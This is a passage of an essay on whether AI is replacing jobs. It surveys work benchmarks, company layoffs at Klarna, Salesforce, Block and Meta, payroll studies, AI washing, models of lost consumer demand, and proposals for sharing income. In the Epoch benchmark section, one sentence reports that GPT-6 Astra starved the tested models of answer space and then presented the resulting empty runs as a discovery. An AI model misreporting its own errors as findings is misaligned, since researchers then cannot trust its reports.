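Models score higher on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index partly because GDPval's tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit language models better than animation or architecture. Scores on other tests of office work fall in between. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that the best model scores 75.5% on tasks in banking, law and consulting that take professionals several hours. On a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in November, 53.9% (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude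 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in these benchmarks are well defined and largely self-contained. In a real office, much of the difficulty is finding out what the client wants or which of several old spreadsheets to use.

Their colleagues at Epoch AI therefore tested models on the institute's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two best models met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its employees. The models did none of the tasks well enough for Epoch to hand them over. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported the empty runs as a discovery about the models. But the researchers had to remove one task, making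 basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met the standard.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at about 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

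### Why a share of tasks is not a share of jobs

OpenAI's 46% does not mean that agents could replace 46% of its researchers. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably keep many that they expect an agent to get wrong. Someone also has to check the agents' work.

Suppose a team gives AI 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and checking each result takes half an hour. If 23 succeed, the team saves 69 hours of work and spends 50 on checking, for a net gain of 19 hours. If 46 succeed, the net gain is 88 hours, so doubling the success rate more than quadruples the saving. If each check took an hour and a half, the team would lose time even at 46%. This may explain why AI can seem useless in a job for years and then become valuable quite suddenly, and why it helps less where mistakes are hard to spot.

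eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes a similar point about an OpenAI figure of 3.1 workdays of agent work, which measures how much the company hands over and not how many researchers it could do without. Measures of use can mislead even more. Masnick's article on Techdirt mentions companies that ranked staff by how much AI they consumed, which is easy to inflate by wasting it.

The tests also leave out most kinds of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations include a task that AI tests cover with at least five questions. In education, 9 of 62 do. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work and anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring or customer service.

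For a freelancer, though, a project is much closer to a job, because a client who accepts an AI's logo doesn't hire a designer to make it. The nearest real-world evidence is a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, described in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. A freelancer's education, history and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, and the hourly rate became more useful.

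By March 2026, the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. Freelancers in exposed trades such as writing were therefore losing work well before AI could complete whole commissions as hard as those in the index. Some clients probably used chatbots to do the work themselves or accepted worse work for less money. The growing importance of price fits the earlier example of the copywriter, whose pay falls because a worse substitute exists. The losses are not uniform, as OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in projects that involve AI.

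### Klarna and Salesforce

Doctorow lists employers whose chatbots failed. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics programme, notes that he also cites an MIT study in which 95% of companies' AI projects had no measurable effect on profits. The 2025 study relied on interviews at about 50 organisations and a review of some 300 public projects. A trial that saves each clerk an hour a week may not show up in profits within a few months, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of whether AI can do a clerk's work, and the experience of particular employers is better evidence.

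Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known case, and both sides cite it. In February 2024 it said an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to raise that year's profit by $40 million. Most of the people who had done this work were employed by outside contractors, so replacing them did not reduce Klarna's own headcount. Later that year, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the number of contracted agents had fallen from 3,000 to 2,000.

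In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, which led to "lower quality", and that it would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human. Many critics of AI treated this as an admission of failure, but the recruitment began as a small pilot with flexible remote workers, and the assistant kept growing. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

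The company's own staff fell from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 by then, while revenue more than doubled. Siemiatkowski attributed the fall largely to a hiring freeze. If a fifth of the staff left each year and nobody replaced them, 5,527 people would become about 2,830 after three years, so the freeze could account for almost all of the fall. Klarna had also dismissed about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, and its lending business can grow without many more people. Klarna's experience shows that a chatbot can take over much of a customer-service department and that a company can rely on it too much, but not how many of the other jobs AI replaced.

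Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, said in a September 2025 podcast that he had reduced support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". AI agents and people were each handling about half of customers' conversations, with similar satisfaction scores. The 44% cut is roughly what one would expect if agents took half the work. The company said it had moved hundreds of these people to other jobs and had stopped replacing those who left.

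Benioff had a commercial interest in promoting the agents, which were Salesforce's own Agentforce, a product it sells to other firms. A few weeks earlier he had told Fortune that AI augments people and that he didn't know whether it replaces them. Still, Salesforce had to keep serving its customers with 4,000 fewer support staff, which makes this the strongest of these cases against Doctorow's view that the systems cannot do the work.

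Some replacements failed outright. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The workers' union said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime. The bank apologised in August and reversed the decision.

### Block and Meta

In February 2026 Block, which runs the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000, and its shares rose sharply. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey wrote that the business was strong, that AI tools had changed what it takes to run a company, and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

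Block had grown from fewer than 4,000 people at the end of 2019 to nearly 13,000 four years later, and Dorsey admitted hiring too many during the pandemic. Even after the cut, the company employed more people than at the end of 2020. AI may have helped the remaining staff cope, but after such rapid growth Block could have made large cuts without it. Unlike Benioff, Dorsey did not name a group of jobs that the tools had taken over, which makes his explanation harder to check.

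Doctorow has said that Meta replaced its coders with chatbots. Meta's statements only partly support this. The company laid off about 8,000 people in May 2026, roughly a tenth of its staff, and it also planned to leave about 6,000 vacancies unfilled. It said the cuts were meant to improve efficiency and offset its other investments, which were mainly in AI infrastructure.

If each of the 8,000 people cost Meta $400,000 a year, dismissing them saved $3.2 billion a year, less than 3% of the $125 billion or more it planned to spend on infrastructure. The saving alone is a weak explanation for the layoffs. Meta's executives also believed that programmers needed less help. In January its finance chief, Susan Li, said output per engineer had risen by 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents.

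Doctorow is right that Meta expects AI to write much of its code and that it cut staff while saying so. But it dismissed about a tenth of its staff, not all of them engineers, and kept many thousands of programmers, who now direct the coding agents. Meta had about 67,000 employees at the end of 2023, after an earlier round of dismissals, and nearly 79,000 two years later. The 2026 cuts would leave about 70,000 if it hired nobody else.

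| Employer | Staff before | Staff after | AI's likely part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna, whole company | 5,527 in 2022 | 2,907 in autumn 2025 | Large in customer service, uncertain elsewhere |
| Salesforce, support staff | 9,000 | About 5,000 in September 2025 | Large, since agents handled half of conversations |
| Block, whole company | More than 10,000 | Just under 6,000 after the cuts of February 2026 | Uncertain, because it had hired too many people |
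| Meta, whole company | About 78,000 in early 2026 | About 70,000 after the cuts of May 2026 | Some, alongside the cost of data centres |

### Young workers in payroll records

Cases like these cannot show whether AI is reducing employment overall, since journalists notice dramatic cuts more than ordinary hiring. Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, studied records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The records gave them monthly employment figures by age and occupation for millions of workers at firms that stayed in the data throughout.

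They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divided them into five groups. Programmers and customer-service workers are in the most exposed group, and health aides are in the least exposed. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in these two groups within the same firm. A firm in trouble may cut young workers in both groups, so comparing them within the firm removes the effect of how the firm is doing.

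The first version, from August 2025, found that since late 2022 employment of young people in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Because the fall is relative, it doesn't mean that 13% of them lost their jobs. If a firm had 100 young people in each group and the least exposed group grew to 110, a relative fall of 13% would leave about 96 in the other. Employment of young programmers fell further, by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022 to July 2025. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew.

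A November 2025 revision put the relative fall in employment at 16%, while pay had changed much less. The threat that lowers the copywriter's salary in the earlier example had therefore not had a large effect on employees' pay, though its effect on Upwork may have been different.

Critics mainly question whether AI is the cause. American interest rates began rising in March 2022, and advertisements for programming jobs were falling before ChatGPT appeared that November. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Comparing workers within a firm does not rule out this last explanation, because a firm that had hired too many young programmers might cut them and keep its young receptionists.

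In an early 2026 follow-up, the Stanford researchers replied that the occupations most exposed to AI were not especially sensitive to interest rates. Higher rates would also not obviously explain why young people's losses were concentrated where AI automates tasks. But programmers are an important part of the exposed group, and their job market had its own boom and bust, so the 16% probably overstates AI's effect.

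Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini, then at Harvard, found the same pattern in different data, the career histories of about 62 million people at 285,000 American firms. Firms that adopted generative AI later employed fewer junior staff than firms that did not, mostly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more. Juniors also make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires, and the same may happen at OpenAI. In The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, and the article predicts that human internships there will be scarce.

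### Why other studies find almost nothing

Studies of the whole workforce have found much smaller effects or none. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had made almost no difference to either by the end of 2024, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved only about 3% of their working time. In the United States, the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed.

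These results are more compatible with the Stanford study than they seem. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 5% of an occupation and their employment falls by 16%, total employment in that occupation falls by only 0.8%, which would be hard to detect in data on the whole occupation. The Danish study also covered people who already had jobs, while the American decline comes largely from people not being hired.

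In February 2026, Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four rich countries. About 70% of the executives' firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, while their employees expected a small rise in employment.

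Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan got a different answer by asking why firms had already made cuts. Of about 1,000 executives they surveyed in December 2025, 60% said their organisations had reduced staff in anticipation of what AI would do. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI already in use. If that is typical, Doctorow is right that many bosses have cut jobs on the promise of AI.

Global forecasts are more optimistic. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy*, the World Economic Forum projects 89 million more jobs worldwide by 2032, of which AI would add only 400,000. The 400,000 is a net figure and could hide large losses, since eliminating 50 million jobs and creating 50.4 million would give the same total.

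### AI washing

Every month the American recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that employers have announced and the reasons they gave. In 2025 employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million cuts. In March 2026 they blamed it for about 15,000 of 60,000, more than any other cause. But American employers lay off or dismiss around 20 million people in an ordinary year, and the 55,000 cuts blamed on AI in 2025 equal about 0.3% of that. The count is also only accurate if employers are truthful about their reasons.

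Some executives have good reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. An executive who cuts jobs after hiring too many people or losing customers can look better to investors by attributing the cuts to AI. Block's share price shows that investors can reward this explanation. If the company sells AI, the explanation also advertises its product. Even Sam Altman, whose company sells AI, said in February 2026 that "there's some AI washing", though he also thought that some of the displacement was real.

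Since March 2025, New York State has required employers who file notice of mass layoffs to say whether automation or AI was a reason. In almost a year, about 160 companies filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, and none said it was. Companies seem much less willing to blame layoffs on AI in an official filing than to investors, so some of the public claims are probably exaggerated.

But the empty boxes do not prove that AI caused no job losses. Employers also have reasons to play down its part. Blaming AI can attract regulators, give a union something to bargain over, or anger customers, as happened to Duolingo. A company may also believe it is cutting layers of management when AI is what lets it do without them.

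Layoff counts understate the number of jobs that AI has removed mainly because they omit jobs that employers leave unfilled, such as those of the support workers who left Salesforce. The Challenger figures can therefore overstate how many announced cuts AI caused and still be far below the total number of jobs it has removed.

What happens after the cuts can help identify AI washing. If AI does the work, output should stay steady without the firm rehiring or spending more on contractors. If the firm had too many people, output will also stay steady, but savings should be similar in departments that barely use AI. If AI can't do the work, complaints will rise and the firm will quietly recruit. By this standard, Salesforce's claim about its support staff is fairly credible, the Commonwealth Bank's was false, and Block has not published enough detail to judge.

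### Which claims the evidence rules out

AI cannot yet do most jobs without people. The best agent fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, no model has met Epoch's standard for its employees, and AI companies are still hiring. Claims to employers that a general-purpose agent can now take over a whole office contradict the test results.

Doctorow's claim that AI cannot do your job is also false as a general statement. AI agents handle half of Salesforce's support conversations, and they now complete about two in five of the freelance projects on which they failed almost completely in 2025. Davenport and Srinivasan's survey does directly support a narrower version of his claim, that many employers cut jobs before they know whether AI can do them.

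The figures for young workers are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI does not reduce jobs at all, which Jensen Huang comes close to making. Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment has not come true, but its deadline is still years away.

These figures do not show whether AI will soon do most jobs, as advocates claim. The Danish data end in 2024, the Stanford revision uses data from 2025, and the Upwork study ends in March 2026. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about tenfold between March and November. Almost all the reassuring statistics therefore describe what employers did with much weaker systems than they can buy now.

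## Who would buy the products if workers lose their wages

Workers are also customers, so a company that replaces its staff takes wages away from people who buy things. Some critics conclude that automating most jobs would wreck the economy. Others find the same fact reassuring, because they think no sensible executive would want to ruin the company's own market. Both conclusions depend on who receives the money that employers stop paying in wages.

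### Reuther, the robots and the cars

In the best-known version of the argument, Henry Ford II, head of the Ford Motor Company, shows Walter Reuther, leader of the car workers' union, a highly automated factory. Ford jokes that Reuther will have trouble getting the robots to pay union dues. Reuther replies, "Henry, how are you going to get them to buy your cars?" Garson O'Toole, in *Quote in the News*, cites a newspaper article that places the exchange in the 1960s and introduces it with "Legend has it".

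The Economist has called the story apocryphal. But O'Toole's website, Quote Investigator, found that Reuther claimed to have had a similar exchange with an unnamed company official in the early 1950s. Something like it therefore probably happened, though Reuther's account is the only evidence, and Henry Ford II seems to have been added to the story later.

Time's *AUTOMATION* reports that the steel executive Benjamin Fairless defended automation by saying that a 1955 car built with the tools of 1908, at 1955 wages, would cost well over $65,000. A new Ford then cost about $2,000. Without the machines, hardly anyone could have bought a car, and Detroit would have had far fewer jobs. Fairless was right about an industry that still needed hundreds of thousands of workers, but he did not say who would buy the cars if it needed none.

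Rushkoff credits the first Henry Ford with understanding that assembly-line workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford. Ford did roughly double many workers' pay in 1914, to $5 a day, but he could not have recovered the cost by selling them cars. The rise came to about $750 a year for each worker and a Model T cost about $500, so even a worker who bought a new one every year would have returned less than the rise cost. Ford's better reason for raising pay was that his workers kept quitting. In 1913 the company hired more than 50,000 people to keep about 14,000 at work.

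The writer Martin Ford applied Reuther's argument to computers in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). He pictured the mass market as a tunnel of lights, in which each light is a consumer and its brightness is how much that person can spend. As machines take over jobs, the lights dim and go out, and businesses lose the buyers who made the machines worth installing. In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), he added that a rich person might buy a dozen cars but would never buy thousands.

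### How each firm can gain while all of them lose

Suppose ten firms pay each worker $50,000 a year, and each worker spends $40,000 of it, split equally among the firms. One firm replaces a worker with an AI system that costs $20,000 a year. It saves $30,000 but loses the $4,000 that the worker used to spend there, so it gains $26,000. The other nine firms lose $4,000 each. Together the ten firms save $30,000 and lose $40,000 in sales, which leaves them $10,000 worse off.

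If all ten firms automate, each ends up $10,000 worse off than if none had. But a firm that didn't automate while the other nine did would be $36,000 worse off, so each firm does better by automating, regardless of what the others do. Economists call the lost sales that fall on other firms a demand externality. An executive who says that no company would want to impoverish its customers is right about the ten firms as a group, but owners pay executives to look after their own firm.

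Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas turn this into a general result in *The AI Layoff Trap*. They assume an industry of *N* identical firms that can all foresee exactly what will happen. Each firm chooses what fraction of its jobs to automate. AI does the same work as the person it replaces for less money, but each additional job is harder to automate. Workers spend a fixed share of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover only part of their pay. In the basic version of the model, owners spend nothing on the industry's products.

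Let *ℓ* be the sales that an industry of *N* firms loses for each automated job. The firm that automates the job bears only *ℓ/N* of this loss, so it keeps automating past the point that would maximise the firms' joint profit. The fraction of jobs automated exceeds the fraction that would maximise joint profit by *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, where *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder as firms automate more jobs. Suppose AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and dismissed workers recover 30% of their pay. With a very large number of firms, the industry then automates twice as many jobs as would maximise its profit.

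A monopoly would have no gap, because it would bear the whole loss itself. More competition widens the gap. AI that produces more than the worker it replaces also widens it, because each firm tries to take customers from the others and their efforts cancel out.

Falk and Tsoukalas reject several popular remedies, which would not change what is profitable for a firm. With a 30% tax on profits, the firm in the example would keep $18,200 of its $26,000 gain and would still replace the worker. An equal payment to every citizen would raise the firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it replaced the worker. A promise among the firms would fail because each would gain by breaking it. Giving workers a share of profits would narrow the gap. Retraining would also narrow it, and could close it if dismissed workers got back to their old pay.

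The remedy Falk and Tsoukalas accept is a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss it causes other firms. In the example the tax is $36,000, so the firm would keep the worker. If the AI system cost only $5,000, the firm would gain $41,000 before the tax and would still automate the job. The ten firms would be better off as a group, because the $45,000 saved would exceed the $40,000 of lost sales. A government would have to find out how many jobs each firm had automated, which is hard when a firm cuts a job by not filling a vacancy. Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that a country that imposed the tax alone might drive automation abroad.

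The paper offers a theory but no data. It suggests looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, but concedes that job losses have not reached the scale at which this would show. Its basic model is also less alarming than Reuther's joke, because prices fall until the firms sell everything they make.

### Where the saved wages go

The $50,000 that the dismissed worker used to earn still goes to someone. The AI supplier receives $20,000 and the firm's owners keep $30,000. The worker used to spend four fifths of the wage, or $40,000, at the ten firms. If the new recipients spend only one fifth of the money there, or $10,000, the firms' sales fall by $30,000, which equals the amount saved by replacing the worker. The ten firms therefore lose jointly only if the recipients spend less than one fifth.

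This calculation includes only the first round of spending. The owners of the nine other firms have lost sales, so they will spend less too. If owners change their spending by the same share *s* of every dollar of profit they gain or lose, and the AI supplier spends that share of its $20,000, the ten firms eventually end up with higher profits only when *s* is above one half.

Falk and Tsoukalas also consider spending by owners, and conclude that it could not remove the externality in a case like this one, because owners would have to spend $1.33 for every dollar saved. But their calculation leaves out the $20,000 paid to the AI supplier. Without that money, the ten firms would lose even if their owners spent everything they saved.

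However, the AI supplier may not spend its money at the same firms as the workers did. AI companies such as Anthropic currently spend more than they earn, but mostly on chips, electricity and buildings. A restaurant near a closed call centre gets little of that money, even if national spending has not fallen.

The dismissed worker may also find another job. In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs were still earning about 25% less several years later. If a worker's pay recovers to $37,500 and the worker spends four fifths of it, the ten firms lose only $10,000 in sales and save $30,000. The firms lose as a group only if dismissed workers recover less than a quarter of their pay. That is unlikely while other employers need people, but quite likely if machines can do the other jobs too. The argument is therefore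 much stronger against full automation than against the layoffs that have happened so far.

### The Citrini scenario

*THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (February 2026), which the investment research firm Citrini Research wrote with the investor Alap Shah, describes what might happen if dismissed workers recovered very little of their lost wages. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028 and is presented as a scenario, not a prediction. In this scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2% and American share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Companies replaced office workers with AI, the workers spent less, and companies that sold less protected their profits by buying more AI and dismissing more people. According to the memo, this loop has "no natural brake".

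Office workers are central to the scenario because they account for so much spending. Citrini says the top 10% of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut spending on non-essentials by 3% to 4%. One character, a product manager who earned $180,000, ends up driving for Uber and earning $45,000.

Share prices fell the next day. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) puts IBM's drop at about 13%, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this was the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, instead attributes IBM's fall to Anthropic's recent announcement that its models could handle COBOL, an old programming language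 that is important to IBM's business. Smith thinks traders panicked about the other companies the memo named.

Flight's *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), written for the trading firm Citadel Securities, answered Citrini's story with current figures. Unemployment was 4.28%, and advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. The title of Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) overstates this, because figures from February 2026 cannot refute a story about 2027 and 2028. The figures do show that the crisis had not begun, which Citrini also said.

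Smith's objection is more damaging. He points out that Citrini uses no explicit model of the economy, so readers cannot tell why the economy crashes in the memo. Its central idea, "Ghost GDP", is output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among households. But statisticians count output when someone buys it or a firm adds it to inventory, and firms do not stockpile goods indefinitely, so if output keeps growing, somebody is buying it.

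In an example from Citrini's memo, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million its workers lose, AI suppliers receive $15 million and the owners keep $15 million. The suppliers and owners might then do some of the buying that the workers no longer can. Total spending would collapse only if they spent very little, yet in the same memo technology companies are spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres.

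A slump could still happen if the recipients saved the money and nobody wanted to borrow it. Central banks can respond by cutting interest rates, and governments can spend more, which is why Smith says we know how to deal with such a crash. Citrini had already argued that no interest rate will bring back a $180,000 salary when an AI agent does the work for $200 a month. Both can be right, because a government can keep total spending up even if the product manager is still driving for Uber.

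Bloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* starts from the same premise as Citrini but reaches the opposite conclusion. The best argument for a boom is that AI would make many things cheaper, but prices would have to fall by 75% to make up for the product manager's loss. Software and legal advice might become that much cheaper, but rent probably would not.

Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists polled around the end of November expected growth to continue, and their most common forecast put the next recession in 2029 or later. They thought its most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending. In Citrini's scenario, AI spending never collapses, and the recession begins by the second quarter of 2027.

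### Buyers who do not live on wages

Consumers buy about two thirds of what the American economy produces, and much of their money comes from wages. If those wages disappeared, four other sources of demand could replace at least part of the lost spending.

The owners of the machines could be the buyers. Americans consume about $21 trillion of goods and services a year, so if a million households did all the buying, each would have to spend $21 million. They could, since one large yacht can cost more than $100 million. But these households would not buy what everyone buys now. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect the very rich to bid up the price of the most beautiful beach and to have no use for a million ordinary houses around Kansas City. Total sales could hold steady while toothpaste makers and supermarkets lost most of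 their customers. A reader of the economist Alex Imas's newsletter doubts that the owners could employ everyone else, even if they preferred human service, because there are so few owners and their time is limited.

Investment could replace more of the lost spending. Like Mechanize's founders, Trammell and Patel expect that once machines need no workers, it will still be worth buying more and more of them. Firms would buy steel, chips and energy from one another in order to expand, and an owner who reinvested nearly everything would buy an enormous amount while consuming very little. Trammell and Patel think such owners would end up with most of the world's wealth. China already has a milder version of this pattern, as households consume only about 40% of its output and investment takes a similar share.

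Even if workers lost their wages, investment would be enough to keep the economy running for as long as its owners wanted it to grow. People usually invest because they expect someone to want the products eventually, but owners can postpone consumption for a very long time, and some may care more about how much they control than about anything they could buy with it.

Governments can also be large buyers. In 1944 the American federal government bought more than two fifths of everything the country produced, mostly for the war. But without wage earners to tax, a government would need another source of money. Citrini describes federal revenue as essentially a tax on human time, so the government would have to tax the owners of the machines or own some of them itself.

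The last possibility is trade between AI-run firms. Trammell and Patel imagine AI entrepreneurs that compete and sell new products to one another. They raise this while discussing an economy in which the state owns all the capital, where they hope people would receive cash and decide what to consume. Such trade could be very large and still depend on consumers. A mill sells flour to a bakery, but the bakery stops buying flour if nobody eats bread.

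### Whether AI systems could be the customers

AI agents can already shop for people. Citrini imagines them searching for a cheaper insurance policy every year and checking more than twenty delivery services for the lowest fee. Such an agent may choose the shop, but it spends its user's money, so it can't buy anything if the user loses a job and the account runs out of money. The simulated shoppers that firms use for market research have no money either.

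Shopping agents may make customers harder to manage, so an executive who wants docile customers should prefer humans. Many companies rely on people being too tired to compare prices or forgetting to cancel a subscription, and an agent doesn't get tired or forget.

In Rushkoff's account, AI billionaires envision AI agents that earn cryptocurrency by working for companies and spend it on energy, memory, network access and computing power. Technology companies could then sell to trillions of AIs instead of 9 billion people.

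If an AI agent earns $100 for translating a manual and spends $60 on computing, the $60 is part of the cost of the translation, like the diesel in a delivery van. The computing company's real customer is the agent's owner, who keeps the remaining $40. The company that paid the $100 must get it from its own customers or investors. However many agents the money passes through, the chain must end with someone who wants something for its own sake, even if that person is only an owner who wants a bigger company.

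An AI system would be a customer if it had its own money and could choose what to do with it. Present law doesn't allow it to own anything. In 2024 a chatbot called Truth Terminal promoted a cryptocurrency, and people sent it tokens that were soon worth more than $1 million, but its developer, Andy Ayrey, controlled the account. Ownership could become less clear if people let agents manage large sums without supervision. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay thinks AIs will probably end up owning most capital, because they will understand new kinds of investment better than people do.

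Such an economy could run without human customers, but it would not need human billionaires either, which makes it an odd thing for them to want. Rushkoff names no executive who has proposed it. In *The Joy of Becoming Worthless…except to each other*, the longer version of his essay, Rushkoff (2025) says he does not believe that technology companies can build this economy, but he worries that they are trying. The plan is therefore Rushkoff's interpretation of what billionaires want, and there is less evidence for it than for Amazon's hope of avoiding new hires.

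### Possible and unjust

An economy can produce a great deal even if most of its people can't buy much. After oil companies found large reserves off Equatorial Guinea in the 1990s, the country's average income rose to the level of some European countries, but about three quarters of its people were below the national poverty line in 2006. The oil industry needed few local workers and sold almost all its oil to foreigners. The world as a whole has no foreign buyers, but owners, investors and governments could buy the products instead, so Reuther's question does not prove that full automation is impossible.

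People shut out of this economy could still work for one another. A dismissed baker could trade bread for a haircut from a dismissed barber. Rushkoff hopes for something like this, with local communities growing food and selling any surplus to the cities of the rich. These communities would need land, which is still affordable in some places. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But they think land might become much more valuable if owners began covering it with solar panels and robot factories, and dismissed workers could not outbid those owners.

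If the owners or the government gave everyone else enough to live well, those people would be ordinary customers again. So an economy without ordinary customers has to be one where most people stay poor even though the machines could easily provide for them. I think that would be unjust, because people would be denied a decent life that the owners could provide at very little cost. Some libertarians would answer that owners who acquired their machines fairly owe nothing to anyone else. But even the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that nobody may claim natural resources in a way that leaves other people worse off than if the resources had stayed free for all to use. An owner who bought the baker's last field for solar panels might well break that rule.

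## Who would receive the income and who would keep power

If machines did the work and their owners sold the output, the money employers now pay in wages would go to the people who own companies, machines and land. Economists measure this shift by the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts it at around 60% in the United States and calls it remarkably stable over the past century. A narrower official measure, covering American businesses outside farming, fell to about 54% in 2025, its lowest since 1947. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain much of it.

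Americans own shares much less equally than they earn wages. According to Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the richest 10% hold 93% of shares. Suppose a town of 100 households produces $10 million of goods a year. Workers receive $6 million, or $60,000 per household if they all earn the same, and shareholders receive the other $4 million. If ten households own 93% of the shares, each of them gets another $372,000, while each of the other 90 gets about $3,100.

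Machines then take over all the work and double the town's output to $20 million, all of which goes to shareholders. The ten households now receive $1.86 million each. The income of the other 90 falls by three quarters, from $63,100 to about $15,600 each.

Growth could eventually make up the loss. The 90 households would regain their original income once output reached about $81 million, eight times the original level. Output would take about 15 years to grow from $20 million to that level at 10% a year, and in the meantime the households would have to live on much less without selling their shares. The example is harsher than reality in one respect, because houses and pensions are more widely owned than shares. But Besiroglu's answer that people can live on rents and dividends works much better for the ten households than for the 90.

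### What technology leaders propose

Sam Altman proposed ways to share this income before ChatGPT came out. In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that power would shift from labour to capital, and that without new policies "most people will end up worse off than they are today". He wanted large companies to give a national fund new shares worth 2.5% of their value each year, and landowners to pay it 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the money and shares among all adult citizens.

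American companies were then worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. Altman assumed that both would double in ten years and that the tax would lower their value by 15%, which leaves $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that raises $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, close to his figure of $13,500. A single person could not live on that in most American cities, though Altman expected AI to make goods much cheaper. If people kept their shares, they would own half of every large company through the fund after about 28 years, but anyone who needed the money for rent would have to sell.

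In April 2026 Altman said, "I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did," as quoted by Weeks in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. He now prefers "collective ownership" of computing power, shares or something else. He had helped pay for a three-year trial of cash payments to about 3,000 low-income Americans (Asia Business Daily, *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*). About 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month, and they worked only about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, who received $50 a month. The trial gives little reason to give up on cash, but it took place when jobs were plentiful, so it could not show what people would need if there were none.

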